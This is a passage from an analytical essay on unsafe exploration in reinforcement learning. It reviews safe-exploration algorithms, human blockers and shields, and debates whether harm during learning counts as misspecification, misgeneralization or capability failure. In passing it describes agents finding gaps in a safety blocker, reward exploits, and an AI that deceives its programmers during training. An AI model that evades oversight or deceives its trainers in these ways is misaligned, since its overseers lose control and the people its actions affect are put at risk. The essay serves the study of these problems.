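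Early methods of this kind have worked well on real machines, but they have to keep track of the whole safe set, which is feasible only for simple controllers with a few adjustable numbers. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, extended the idea to agents that learn a model of their environment. ActSafe keeps every model that is consistent with the data so far and calculates the expected cost of a policy under the worst of them. It then adds a new policy π to the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

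worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much more π could cost than π′. In the speed example, D is 50 times the difference in speed.

ActSafe ignores the task's reward at first. In each episode, it picks the policy in the safe set whose results it is least sure about, because those results will narrow down the models and enlarge the set the most. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward within the set. Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost limit and the final policy is nearly the best that the agent could have reached.

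That guarantee is limited, because the agent can only reach policies connected to its starting point by a chain of safe ones. Suppose the robot's wheels shudder dangerously between 1.2 and 1.5 metres per second but run smoothly at 1.6. The robot will never discover that 1.6 is safe, because it cannot cross the dangerous range to get there. The proof also assumes that the environment changes smoothly and that designers know how smoothly. The agent may also need a great deal of exploration, because the number of episodes required by the proof grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

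As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe never violated the safety constraints over ten episodes. A variant that relied on its average model and ignored that model's possible error did violate them. ActSafe's caution somewhat reduced its reward.

As and colleagues also ran a practical version on Safety Gym tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It exceeded the safety limit much less than CPO and two more recent methods did, and earned slightly less reward than one of them. But a neural network with random weights cannot predict which actions are dangerous, so every agent first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5 percent of the data, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare the warm-up to practice under supervision. That is reasonable if, for example,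 a hospital can provide a padded room for it, but the image experiments do not demonstrate safety from the first step.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe ignores the reward during its first phase, so it may do its job badly during that time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and propose SOOPER, an algorithm that pursues reward from the beginning. SOOPER needs a policy that is safe but may be mediocre, which designers can obtain from a simulator or existing data.

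During each run, SOOPER adds up the cost so far. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if it takes that action and then hands over to the cautious policy. It goes ahead only if

cost so far + pessimistic forecast < d.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 12. If it forecasts a further cost of 10 for passing through a crowded corridor, the total is 22 and the robot can try it. If it forecasts 14, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. As the robot gathers data, its forecasts become less pessimistic, so it can explore further before the cautious policy takes over.

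SOOPER does its riskiest exploration in a learned simulation. A simulated run ends whenever the agent would have to hand control to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where it would have to hand over control, unless doing so is the best option available.

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every episode with high probability, and they bound the total reward it loses while learning. They report that it was safer and earned more reward than other leading methods on Safety Gym and a second benchmark. They also tested it on real hardware.

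Its guarantee relies on the cautious policy and on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. If designers train the cautious policy in a simulator, they have to know how far the simulator can differ from reality. If no simulated patient ever steps backwards out of a doorway, the robot's forecast might look pessimistic but still be too low. A fallback that drives slowly down the middle of the corridor could then hit somebody.

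### Blocking individual actions

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any action that it classifies as unsafe. The agent can otherwise learn with an ordinary algorithm. At the cliff described earlier, a shield would have to block only 11 moves to keep the Q-learning agent from ever falling, even on its first day and with one move in ten still random.

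A shield for a real robot also has to look ahead, because a robot one step from a collision may be unable to stop in time. Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop. If it chooses an action once a second, the shield can let it drive on when a person is 5 metres ahead, because it will still have 3 metres left at the next choice. At 3 metres the shield must make it brake, because another second at full speed would leave only 1 metre.

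The shield therefore needs a model of what the actions do. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the shield would let it drive on when it should already be slowing down. The calculation also assumes the person stands still.

Designers can add a filter to almost any learning algorithm, but As and colleagues warn that the filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If it blocks every unfamiliar corridor, the robot stays safe but never finds the shortest route. This may be acceptable in a hospital, where a slow delivery does less harm than a collision, but the robot will not learn the best safe policy.

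A human supervisor can take the place of the model. Saunders and colleagues, whose Atari experiments with penalties appear above, had a person watch the agent for about four hours and block any action that would have caused a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. For simple catastrophes, like the one in Pong, this prevented every accident without slowing the agent's learning. The blocker stops learning once it takes over, so unlike the penalized agents, it does not forget what it learned.

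When catastrophes were harder to recognize, the blocker reduced accidents but did not eliminate them, because the agent encountered situations where the blocker made mistakes. An agent that is rewarded for a forbidden action will tend to find such mistakes, because training reinforces the action whenever the blocker fails to stop it.

Human labour is a further obstacle. If a dangerous moment occurs once in 10,000 seconds of driving and the blocker needs 1,000 examples, somebody would have to watch for 10 million seconds, or nearly 2,800 hours. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their approach would need an infeasible amount of labour in more complex environments. The supervisor also has to recognize the danger and react in time, which would be difficult if the robot were about to open a door and neither of them had seen what was behind it.

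### Learning about accidents that have not happened

A supervisor can also judge imagined behaviour, so that the agent learns about a danger without encountering it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It deals with cases like the blocked fire exit, where the robot has not yet learned the penalty.

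ReQueST first trains a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The model then generates short imaginary episodes, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the reward from these labels. The algorithm looks for four types of episodes: those on which the networks disagree, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those that differ most from earlier examples. Episodes with high predicted reward help catch exploits, because the user can see when the behaviour is in fact undesirable.

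The imaginary episodes must also be realistic enough for a user to understand. ReQueST therefore chooses the episode that maximizes

usefulness of the episode + λ log(probability of the episode),

where the model of the environment supplies the probability, and λ here sets the importance of realism. If λ is 0, the user may see impossible scenes. If it is very high, the user sees only ordinary behaviour and never gets to label a rare accident.

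In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting reward model recognized all of the unsafe states, and the agent trained on it never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues used for comparison recognized none of these states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Simulated users supplied the labels, so the experiment did not test whether people would label imaginary accidents correctly or be willing to do so for hours.

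ReQueST also leaves some of the original problem unsolved. To train the model of the environment, Reddy and colleagues let an agent act at random and recorded what happened. In a hospital, that would mean letting the robot move randomly around the wards before anybody had taught it what to avoid. They suggest that designers could use safe demonstrations by experts instead. But a model trained only on careful driving may be bad at predicting crashes, which the user most needs to see.

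### Average limits and individual harm

An agent can comply with a limit on average cost and still treat some people very badly. In Safety Gym, an agent would meet the limit exactly if it took 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode, or if it took none in 39 episodes out of 40 and was unsafe at every step of the other one.

Designers can instead limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. By this measure, the first of those agents fails in every episode and the second in 2.5 percent of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained policy training to limits of this kind. Like CPO, its algorithm adjusts each update to keep the policy within the limit. If the initial policy is safe, with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small amount, which depends on the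 bias of the estimates and the number of episodes used for each update.

The number of runs can be very large. To estimate an average to within ε at every update, the theorem asks for at least

N = 2B² log(4/δ′)/ε²

runs per update, where B is the largest possible value of a single estimate and δ′ is the permitted chance of error per update. Suppose the engineers want to know the robot's collision probability to within one percentage point and to be 99 percent confident over 1,000 updates. Then B is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ′ is 0.00001, which gives about 258,000 runs for every update. The theorem sets a second condition, for the direction of the update, that becomes more demanding as the network gets larger.

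No hospital could carry out that many deliveries, but a simulator might. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, then transferred them without further training to a humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The robot results are therefore evidence that a policy trained under such limits can work on real hardware, although the exploration itself took place only in simulation.

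Limiting the probability of an accident protects runs more evenly, but it can still concentrate the risk on some people, because different runs involve different people. If the robot is allowed to injure someone in one delivery out of 10,000, it could stay within that limit even if everyone it injured was a patient on the same narrow ward. The engineers could set a separate limit for each ward, but they would need enough data from every ward to check that the robot meets it.

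Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look at harm to individuals more directly. Under their counterfactual definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than a reference action would have.

In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of these decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. If everyone has surgery first and medication second, the total is 29 and a quarter of the decisions do harm. Maximizing the total therefore doubles the number of harmful decisions for a gain of one point.

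Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty from the outcome of each action:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate,

where the harm rate is the proportion of similar patients whom the action would leave worse off, and β sets how much that matters. At the second decision, surgery has an average outcome of 3 and medication 2.75. Surgery harms half of the patients, so its adjusted outcome is 3 − 0.5β, and medication is better once β is more than 0.5. This still doesn't protect every individual, since a large enough average benefit can outweigh the penalty.

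The harm rate is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without surgery. Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two outcomes are related. If both follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ(−(average benefit)/σ), with σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each outcome varies between patients, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is 0, surgery harms about 24 percent of patients. If ρ is 0.9, it harms about 1.3 percent. The records would look the same in either case, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values for ρ.

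The method learns from existing records, including data on HIV treatment, so the agent does not experiment on anyone. An agent that had to collect its own data would need to try both treatments on similar patients before it could estimate how many each one harms. Even a perfect estimate for the group would not identify which patients were harmed.

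## Whether the case reduces to misspecification or to misgeneralization

Misspecification and misgeneralization each explain some of the harm that agents do while exploring. In some cases the designers specified the task badly by leaving out the harm done during learning, and in others the agent generalized badly from its earlier experience. Someone who defends the two-way split might argue from these cases that exploration is not a separate source of misalignment. But neither explanation fits the robot that turns at random into a patient, unless defenders define one of the terms so broadly that almost any accident would qualify.

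### Scoring every step of learning

The hospital's engineers care about every patient the robot meets, including those it meets on its first day. If they nevertheless choose a training method for the quality of the policy it ends with, they are optimizing something other than what they want. Let V_k again be the expected reward of the policy that the robot uses in episode k, out of K episodes. The engineers optimize

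V_K

although they care about

V_1 + V_2 + … + V_K.

Leike and colleagues' island environment has this gap, since its score can ignore accidents during learning. One could call the gap a misspecification.

This comes close to explaining the falls at the cliff. Q-learning prepares the agent for a time when its random moves have stopped, and designers who cared fully about performance during training would have chosen Sarsa or a smaller ε. But the reward matched what the designers wanted throughout, because the agent lost 100 points for each fall during training too, so their mistake was in the choice of algorithm.

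Scoring every step also does not fix the agent's ignorance. The robot in front of the two buttons is scored from its first step, and it still loses at least half of the available reward in one of the two worlds. A higher penalty would make avoiding the bad button more important, but it would not help the robot identify which button is bad.

A commenter who defended the distinction between the two sources proposed checking for misspecification by looking for a moment in training when the system was rewarded for something its programmers did not intend. This happened many times with the boat in the lagoon. When the robot hits a patient, which the engineers also did not intend, it loses 1,000 points, so the feedback is working.

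Misspecification is a better explanation when designers pay the agent to explore. In their work on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues treat a specification as incorrect if the best behaviour by its own measure is undesirable. At the top of the stairs, an ordinary reward passes this test, because the policy that maximizes it never steps over the edge. A reward with an entropy bonus can fail. Suppose the three harmless moves are equally good, the fatal one is worse by 1,000 points, and the weight τ on entropy is 200. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus then steps over the edge with probability

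exp(−1000/200) / (3 + exp(−1000/200)) ≈ 0.0022,

or about once in 450 passes. This robot would keep falling however long it trained, and the training signal would be to blame. With τ at 50, the probability is below one in a billion, though only once the robot has learned the penalty.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

Another explanation is that the designers left out a constraint. For example, a learning robot might collide with people because the designers never set a limit on collisions. Hubinger similarly said he would generally count such constraints as part of the base objective, by which he meant the actual reward function, "only specified slightly differently". Constrained optimization would then be mostly a form of reward engineering. But he said a constraint also contributes to safe exploration to the extent that it limits across-episode exploration.

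The disputed cases fall under that exception. Suppose the designers at the cliff add a limit of 0.01 falls per attempt. If the limit applies to the policy that Q-learning is learning, it changes nothing, because that policy never falls. The limit has to apply to the moves the agent makes, including the random ones. Even the long path along the top row then exceeds it, because the agent begins each attempt in a cell where it steps into the cliff with probability 0.025. To comply, the designers have to reduce ε in that cell to about 0.04 or less, which changes how the agent gathers data but not its task.

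An agent can also have a correct limit from the start and exceed it while it learns, like the robot that went 70 percent over its limit before it complied. That robot had a complete specification but had not yet learned which actions counted toward the limit.

### Calling every failure a failure to specify

Besides the reward, designers choose the training data, the simulator and the learning algorithm, and one can count all of these as part of the specification. A commenter in an online discussion of the two sources observed that any failure to generalize is then a failure to specify, because the designers did not specify the training regimen that would have given them what they wanted. The commenter took this as a reason to distinguish instead between an objective that departs from the designers' intention and an AI that departs from the objective.

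On the wide reading, the coin case is also a misspecification, because the designers failed to put coins in random places. So is every accident of exploration, because the designers could always have picked a smaller ε, found a mentor or supplied a safe starting policy. Every case then falls on the misspecification side of the two-way split, and the split amounts to the claim that misbehaviour results from something the designers did or neglected to do, which no accident could count against.

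This reading also leads engineers to the wrong repairs. Rohin Shah wrote in 2023 that one of the main advantages of sorting failures by whether the feedback was bad is that it helps designers choose a remedy. They can fix a bad feedback process, he argued, and respond to poor generalization with more varied training data. An engineer who hears that the robot's swerve was a misspecification will probably look at the penalty first. But the chance of a random left turn stays at 2.5 percent whether she raises the penalty from 1,000 points to a million or trains the robot in a thousand more corridors.

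The essay *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends deciding how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. Its example is an AI that might kidnap people. If the AI is narrow, it seems unreasonable to expect its designers to write a rule against kidnapping or provide training data about it, and people feel that the training process should handle it. Kidnapping is within the scope of what an artificial general intelligence might do, so its designers' responsibility looks different.

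In the hospital case, a sensible division would make the reward function responsible for ranking outcomes and the training process responsible for finding out which actions injure people, while injuring as few as possible. The reward function ranked outcomes correctly when it put an injury at 1,000 points, so unsafe exploration would be a failure of the training process. But a training process can fail without producing a system that generalizes badly.

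Another participant in these discussions proposed splitting bad behaviour into two groups. Either the behaviour would have earned a high reward, in which case the objective was wrong, or it would not have, in which case training failed to optimize fully. The split has no gaps because the second group contains everything outside the first. The falls at the cliff clearly belong to the second group, but so do slow learning, clumsiness and every kind of incompetence, which makes the group far wider than goal misgeneralization.

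### Three ways to sort a failure

Researchers often call misspecification "outer misalignment" and goal misgeneralization "inner misalignment". Shah tested how reliably they use these labels by quizzing more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, programmers train an AI to write code and always judge correctly whether its contributions are useful. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend their days approving useless contributions. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In a second scenario, the same things happen, but the AI had noticed during training that it was being trained and had written useful code to deceive the programmers. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. The second scenario only adds detail to the first, so the two majority answers are inconsistent. Shah concluded that most researchers' intuitions about the labels were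 confused and examined three ways to make the labels precise.

An objective-based method compares the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they use, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is misspecification, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is misgeneralization. Shah objected that the design objective is often unclear, because nobody knows what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up. A commenter replied that asking the designers would often settle this, but that their answer is irrelevant because a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the system.

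At the cliff, the design objective is perfectly clear and the trouble is with the revealed one. The agent takes a path of 13 steps with 0.32 falls per arrival, although a path of 17 steps would bring the falls down to about 0.03. Suppose an observer knows about the random moves and assumes that the agent allows for them. It apparently accepts about 0.3 extra falls to save 4 steps, so ignoring detours and repeated steps, a fall must matter to it less than

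4/0.295 ≈ 14 points.

The true penalty is 100, so the observer would conclude that the agent had learned the wrong goal, when Q-learning had only ignored the random moves. The method can therefore find a misgeneralized goal where there is none if the observer is wrong about what the agent takes into account.

Under a generalization-based method, a failure is one of specification if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and one of generalization if that feedback was good but the system behaves badly on new inputs. Someone still has to decide what counts as good feedback. It might mean rewarding useful code, or rewarding it only if the AI wrote it for the right reasons, and this choice changes the answers in the quiz.

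Root-cause analysis classifies a failure by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were mainly responsible. Inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which of several rules a system learns when all of them fit its data. Shah thought this was a general improvement on the other two methods but hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and the inductive biases were at fault if hardly any change would have helped. No change to the rewards would have prevented the swerve, but the inductive biases weren't at fault either, since the robot had correctly learned that a left turn was its worst move.

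Shah advised against sorting every failure. He thought the boat and the coin were clean cases but many others were mixed. The DeepMind plan, which he later co-wrote, names just two sources of failure. This is compatible with his advice, because the list can be complete even if most failures come from both sources. A failure that came from neither would contradict the plan.

### Cutting the timeline before the harm

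A commenter objected that the generalization-based method does not cover every case. If developers created a superintelligence with good feedback and no distribution shift, meaning that its inputs never change in character, those conditions would not rule out a catastrophe during training.

Shah replied that one can extend the method to online learning by choosing a moment and treating all earlier inputs as training data and all later ones as test data. For a catastrophe during training, the right moment is when the system begins to carry out its plan. If the feedback before then was good, the catastrophe is a failure to generalize.

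Shah and colleagues had already drawn such a distinction in 2022 for Tree Gridworld, an environment that never resets, in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent begins by moving at random and rarely chops, so there are usually 10 trees. As its skill improves, it chops down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment and then earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain. When the researchers removed the small chance of regrowth from bare ground, the agent still drove the trees extinct, this time permanently.

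The reward in Tree Gridworld is correct, and the harm happens during learning. Shah and colleagues count everything before the collapse as training data. Until then, better chopping had always earned more reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fitted the agent's experience equally well. Their diagnosis of goal misgeneralization is convincing. But the agent cut down the last trees because chopping had been rewarded before, not to test what would happen. The example shows that harm during learning can be misgeneralization, but it leaves open whether harm from an experiment can be too.

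Shah's reply also drew the objection that every input after the cut might be identical to one before it, with good feedback throughout, leaving nothing new to generalize to. Shah conceded that "generalization" would be a misleading name for such a failure, although the method would still give a definite answer. He accepted this because he considered it a single edge case that he did not expect to occur.

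### Where the cut works

That edge case occurs all the time at the cliff. The agent can act in only 37 cells, and once it has visited them all, every later input repeats an earlier one. Its random moves still take it over the edge. Shah's expectation was reasonable for his subject, which was catastrophes, because a superintelligence acting in the world would hardly ever see exactly the same input twice.

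The problem doesn't require exact repetition, however. The hospital robot never gets the same camera image twice, and it can rank its moves correctly in every new corridor while the random rule ignores the ranking. Suppose we make the cut just before it hits the patient. The chance of a random left turn is 2.5 percent, as it was on every earlier pass. If the robot had generalized badly, it would behave worse after the cut than before.

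The distinction works better when the agent doesn't know what its action will do. In the earlier hospitals, trying unfamiliar doors had worked out well, and the robot applied this experience to a door with a nurse behind it. That is poor generalization, but probably not of a goal. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. By their provisional definition, it has a capability if designers could quickly tune it to do the task well. Quick tuning would not let the robot know that somebody was behind this door, so its failure looks more like capability misgeneralization. If the robot could open doors slowly but had learned to push them, the case would be closer to the coin example.

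Shah and colleagues say misgeneralization is possible when two candidate policies both do well on the training data but behave differently afterwards. The robot in front of the two buttons has no training data, so any two policies meet the first condition. A wrong first press therefore counts as misgeneralization, even though the robot had no experience to generalize from.

The blocked fire exit is the example that best supports reducing unsafe exploration to misgeneralization. Before it blocked the exit, the robot had parked in many places without a penalty. That experience fits "park wherever it is convenient" and "park wherever it is convenient except in front of fire exits" equally well, just as the CoinRun agent's training fit both "go right" and "reach the coin". The robot can predict that it will block the exit, it parks competently, and it behaves as though exits did not matter. It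 is fair to call this goal misgeneralization. The main difference from CoinRun is that the robot keeps learning and can correct itself after the first penalty.

If a robot with a neural network forgets that penalty and blocks the exit again a year later, misgeneralization no longer explains the mistake, because the earlier data include both the situation and the correct feedback. The robot learned the right behavior and then lost it, which is a different fault from applying a lesson too broadly.

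When an agent takes a gamble with known odds, it can cause harm without misspecification or misgeneralization. The robot that tried the laundry passage had good feedback and estimated every probability correctly, including the chance that the porter would be injured. But it is doubtful whether anything failed.

Plaut interprets a wide range of AI safety failures as misgeneralization, but he draws a stricter boundary than Shah. In his view, problems that also occurred in the training environment are clearly not misgeneralization, whether the developers saw them and did nothing or missed them because they were rare. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting somebody on each delivery. Over 10,000 training deliveries, there is about a 90 percent chance that the engineers never see a collision. Over a million deliveries on the wards, they should expect about ten. Since neither the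 robot nor the hospital has changed, these collisions show only that the training period was too short to reveal the risk.

Hubinger's preferred definitions exclude, for another reason, much of the harm done in training. For him, outer alignment means that the reward would encourage good behaviour in the limit of infinite data, and inner alignment means that the model training produces behaves well according to that reward. An agent with infinite data has nothing left to find out, and developers judge the finished model after it has learned not to fall down the stairs. A robot can therefore be aligned in both senses even if it had many serious accidents during training.

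Dividing the timeline at a convenient moment can also hide what matters about the harm. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* lists several differences that people often conflate when they contrast training with deployment: whether the model is still changing, whether its mistakes do serious harm, whether it is sealed off from the real world, and whether its inputs are shifting. These differences don't always occur together. An expensive robot can damage itself in training, and an agent that becomes more competent may reach situations it could not reach before. The essay recommends naming the property on which an argument depends. For unsafe exploration, that property is how much harm mistakes do. Shah's division only separates earlier inputs from later ones, so it does not distinguish a dented skirting board from a patient's death.

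### When correct feedback comes too late

Ngo's essay offers another way to classify failures in systems that keep learning in deployment, based on how easily their goals change in response to rewards. Suppose a policy's goals change quickly enough that its developers can train it out of bad behaviour as soon as they notice it. If it still causes a bad outcome, Ngo attributes that mainly to the rewards the developers chose during deployment, and calls it an online outer alignment failure. If the goals barely respond to new rewards, the explanation must be the rewards given earlier in training or strong inductive biases.

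The hospital robot's first blocking of the fire exit is neither misspecification nor misgeneralization. The robot would respond to a single penalty, so its goals are flexible. The engineers had already chosen the right penalty, but the robot could not receive it until it had blocked an exit. Better rewards therefore could not have prevented the first incident, because the robot needed information about the penalty before it acted.

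Ngo partly recognizes this problem when he asks how many training steps a goal can take to change before the failure stops counting as an online outer one. He sees no need for a sharp boundary between 10 steps and 100,000, but suggests that anyone who wants one could follow Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and base it on how quickly the system can do irreparable harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can cause a catastrophe, which Ngo notes even very good feedback is unlikely to prevent.

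Christiano's argument for the low-stakes case explains why the two-way split seems complete to many people. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers keep retraining it on the decisions that arise, and it adapts before the losses add up to much. Distribution shift is then a minor worry, and the main difficulty is finding a good objective.

To make this precise, let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves perfectly from then on. Let k be the number of decisions it makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Over T decisions, the aim is to stay within about

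ρ × k × √T

of what an aligned system would achieve, apart from a constant factor. Christiano reaches this by adding up the loss from each decision. For a perfect objective and a mathematically convenient class of problems, known as convex problems, standard results on online learning keep the total that low. For neural networks he has only a heuristic argument, which he considers good enough to proceed on.

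Suppose each of the robot's deliveries is one decision worth up to 10 points, and the engineers retrain it every 100 deliveries. Over 10,000 deliveries, 100,000 points are available. If the worst decision loses 1 point, the expression is 1 × 100 × 100 = 10,000 points, a tenth of the total. If the worst decision loses 1,000 points, the expression is 10 million points, 100 times the total, and the guarantee is useless. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the expression would fall below the total points available after about 100 million deliveries.

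Christiano's definition assumes that the system sometimes explores by acting at random, so that one can say what each possible decision would have led to. This exploration is tolerable in his setting because ρ is small. The low-stakes assumption plays much the same role as ergodicity in learning theory, because it excludes traps that an agent could fall into within a few steps.

When stakes are low, correct feedback arrives in time and the harm from exploration is minor, but when stakes are high, correct feedback can arrive after someone has died. Ngo reserves the term "online outer alignment failure" for low-stakes settings in which better feedback could have changed the policy's goals in time. A robot with flexible goals, correct feedback and the power to kill somebody on its first attempt falls outside that category, and it doesn't have the persistent wrong goal that would put it in another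 one.

Christiano suggests dividing the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, though he says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second part. Unsafe exploration fits this division easily. A robot testing a new route belongs under low stakes if the worst result is a late delivery, and under catastrophes if the route runs through an operating theatre. Shah objected that nobody can sort real failures this way, because stakes are a property of the environment and the real world is always high-stakes. Shah is right about the world as a whole, but engineers can still restrict a robot to experiments whose results they can put right. Christiano points out that a good objective would remain essential even when stakes are low, because a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

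### What a counterexample would have to be

The two-way split is a claim about misalignment, so an accident refutes it only if the accident is a case of misalignment that comes from neither misspecification nor misgeneralization. How much damage the accident does is irrelevant to whether it refutes the claim.

A counterexample from exploration therefore has to meet four conditions. The harm must come from an action that served to gather experience. The feedback must have been correct, both before the action and in response to it. The agent must not have been competently pursuing some other goal that fitted its earlier experience. The harm must also count as misalignment by a definition that defenders of the split between misspecification and misgeneralization could accept.

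The robot's random turn into the patient and the falls at the cliff meet all but the last of these conditions. The first blocked fire exit probably fails the condition about goals, and the laundry passage is hard to call misalignment on any definition. The treatment-room case depends on whether the robot could have opened the door more carefully.

The remaining condition is hard to satisfy together with the one about goals. Ngo prefers to define a misaligned policy as one that has learned final goals which correlate poorly with human preferences, and he adds that a policy without any goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. On that definition, a robot with the right goal cannot be misaligned, and a robot on its first day of training may be neither, because it may not have goals yet. Exploration without a wrong goal could then never be a counterexample to the split, but only because the definition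 excludes most of the harm in question.

If misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the designers intend, the random turn may well count. A defender could answer that the engineers chose the random rule. The DeepMind plan is harder to refute, because it classifies harm that the system did not know it would cause under "mistakes". The door case fits that category, since the robot did not know that anybody was behind the door. The swerve fits less clearly, because the robot's estimates already ranked the left turn as its worst move.

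## Whether unsafe exploration is a capability failure or an alignment failure

People who deny that harm from exploration is misalignment usually call it a capability failure. On this view, the agent had the right aims but lacked the knowledge or skill to pursue them safely. The label matters because companies already spend billions of dollars a year making AI systems more capable, so if exploring agents lack only capability, safety researchers can largely leave the problem to others. Whether the failure is one of capability depends on whether we judge the agent by what it was trying to do, what it knew, or how well it did by its own standards.

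### What the agent was trying to do

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such assistants can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect because they don't know enough about the world, or notice a side effect without realizing that the operator would mind it. Christiano counts all of these as errors by an aligned assistant, because he uses the word "aligned" to describe motives. Teaching the assistant more would improve the work without making the assistant more aligned. He called this kind of alignment "intent alignment" on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). His typical misaligned system works at cross purposes to humanity, for example because it wants a lot of paperclips.

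Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned because the assistant is still trying to do what the operator wants.

The robot that pushed open the treatment-room door is like an assistant who knows too little about the world. The robot that blocked the fire exit is more like the assistant who bought apples, because it knew what it was doing but didn't know that the engineers objected. The robot that swerved into the patient is like an assistant whose elbow someone has bumped, and it is hard to say that it made an error at all. None of the three is misaligned on Christiano's test.

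An aligned assistant also has to decide when to ask. Christiano says it should consider how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that parking in a certain spot carries a 500-point penalty, and taking up a nurse's time with a question carries a 1-point penalty. Parking without asking has an expected penalty of 5 points, so the robot should ask. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is only half a point, so it parks. Christiano would still call the robot aligned if the spot turned out to be a fire exit, because an aligned assistant can also misjudge when to ask.

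The test is hard to apply to the agents that provide most of the evidence on unsafe exploration. Christiano says it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI system. He thinks it would be a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective that training optimized, just as it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximize reproductive fitness because evolution optimized them for it. He also says it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with an operator it cannot recognize or communicate with. The Q-learning agent at the cliff has a table of values for 48 cells and no representation of its designers. It is therefore probably neither aligned nor misaligned in Christiano's sense, so the test does not classify the clearest case of unsafe exploration.

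For more capable agents, it can be hard to tell a mistaken belief about what the operator wants from a wrong goal. A reviewer of Christiano's essay raised this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. If the system makes bad assumptions about behaviour, it may infer an entirely wrong reward, and it is unclear whether it is then still trying to do what the person wants. The reviewer feared that a well-meaning system could mistakenly pursue sophisticated plans with catastrophic results. A defender of the test replied that this was possible but would be surprising. He argued that an agent could hardly be called aligned if it took an irreversible action that it could predict the user would forbid. This reply works for agents that can predict the objection, but the robot at the fire exit had not yet learned that the engineers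 would object.

Shah welcomed Christiano's definition because it splits the problem into motivation and competence. He argued that a system that tries to do what we want can make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai objected that the split moves some crucial and urgent problems into competence, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation, and implies that they matter less. Christiano replied that he shouldn't have written that the problems he left out were less urgent, since it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities.

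His concession applies to exploration too. One can accept that a robot was pursuing the right goal when it injured a nurse and still think preventing such injuries is urgent.

### What the system knew

In the DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would cause such harm, they call it a mistake. For example, an agent that runs a power grid may burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

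They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. The system doesn't need to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to predict it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the harm is a mistake.

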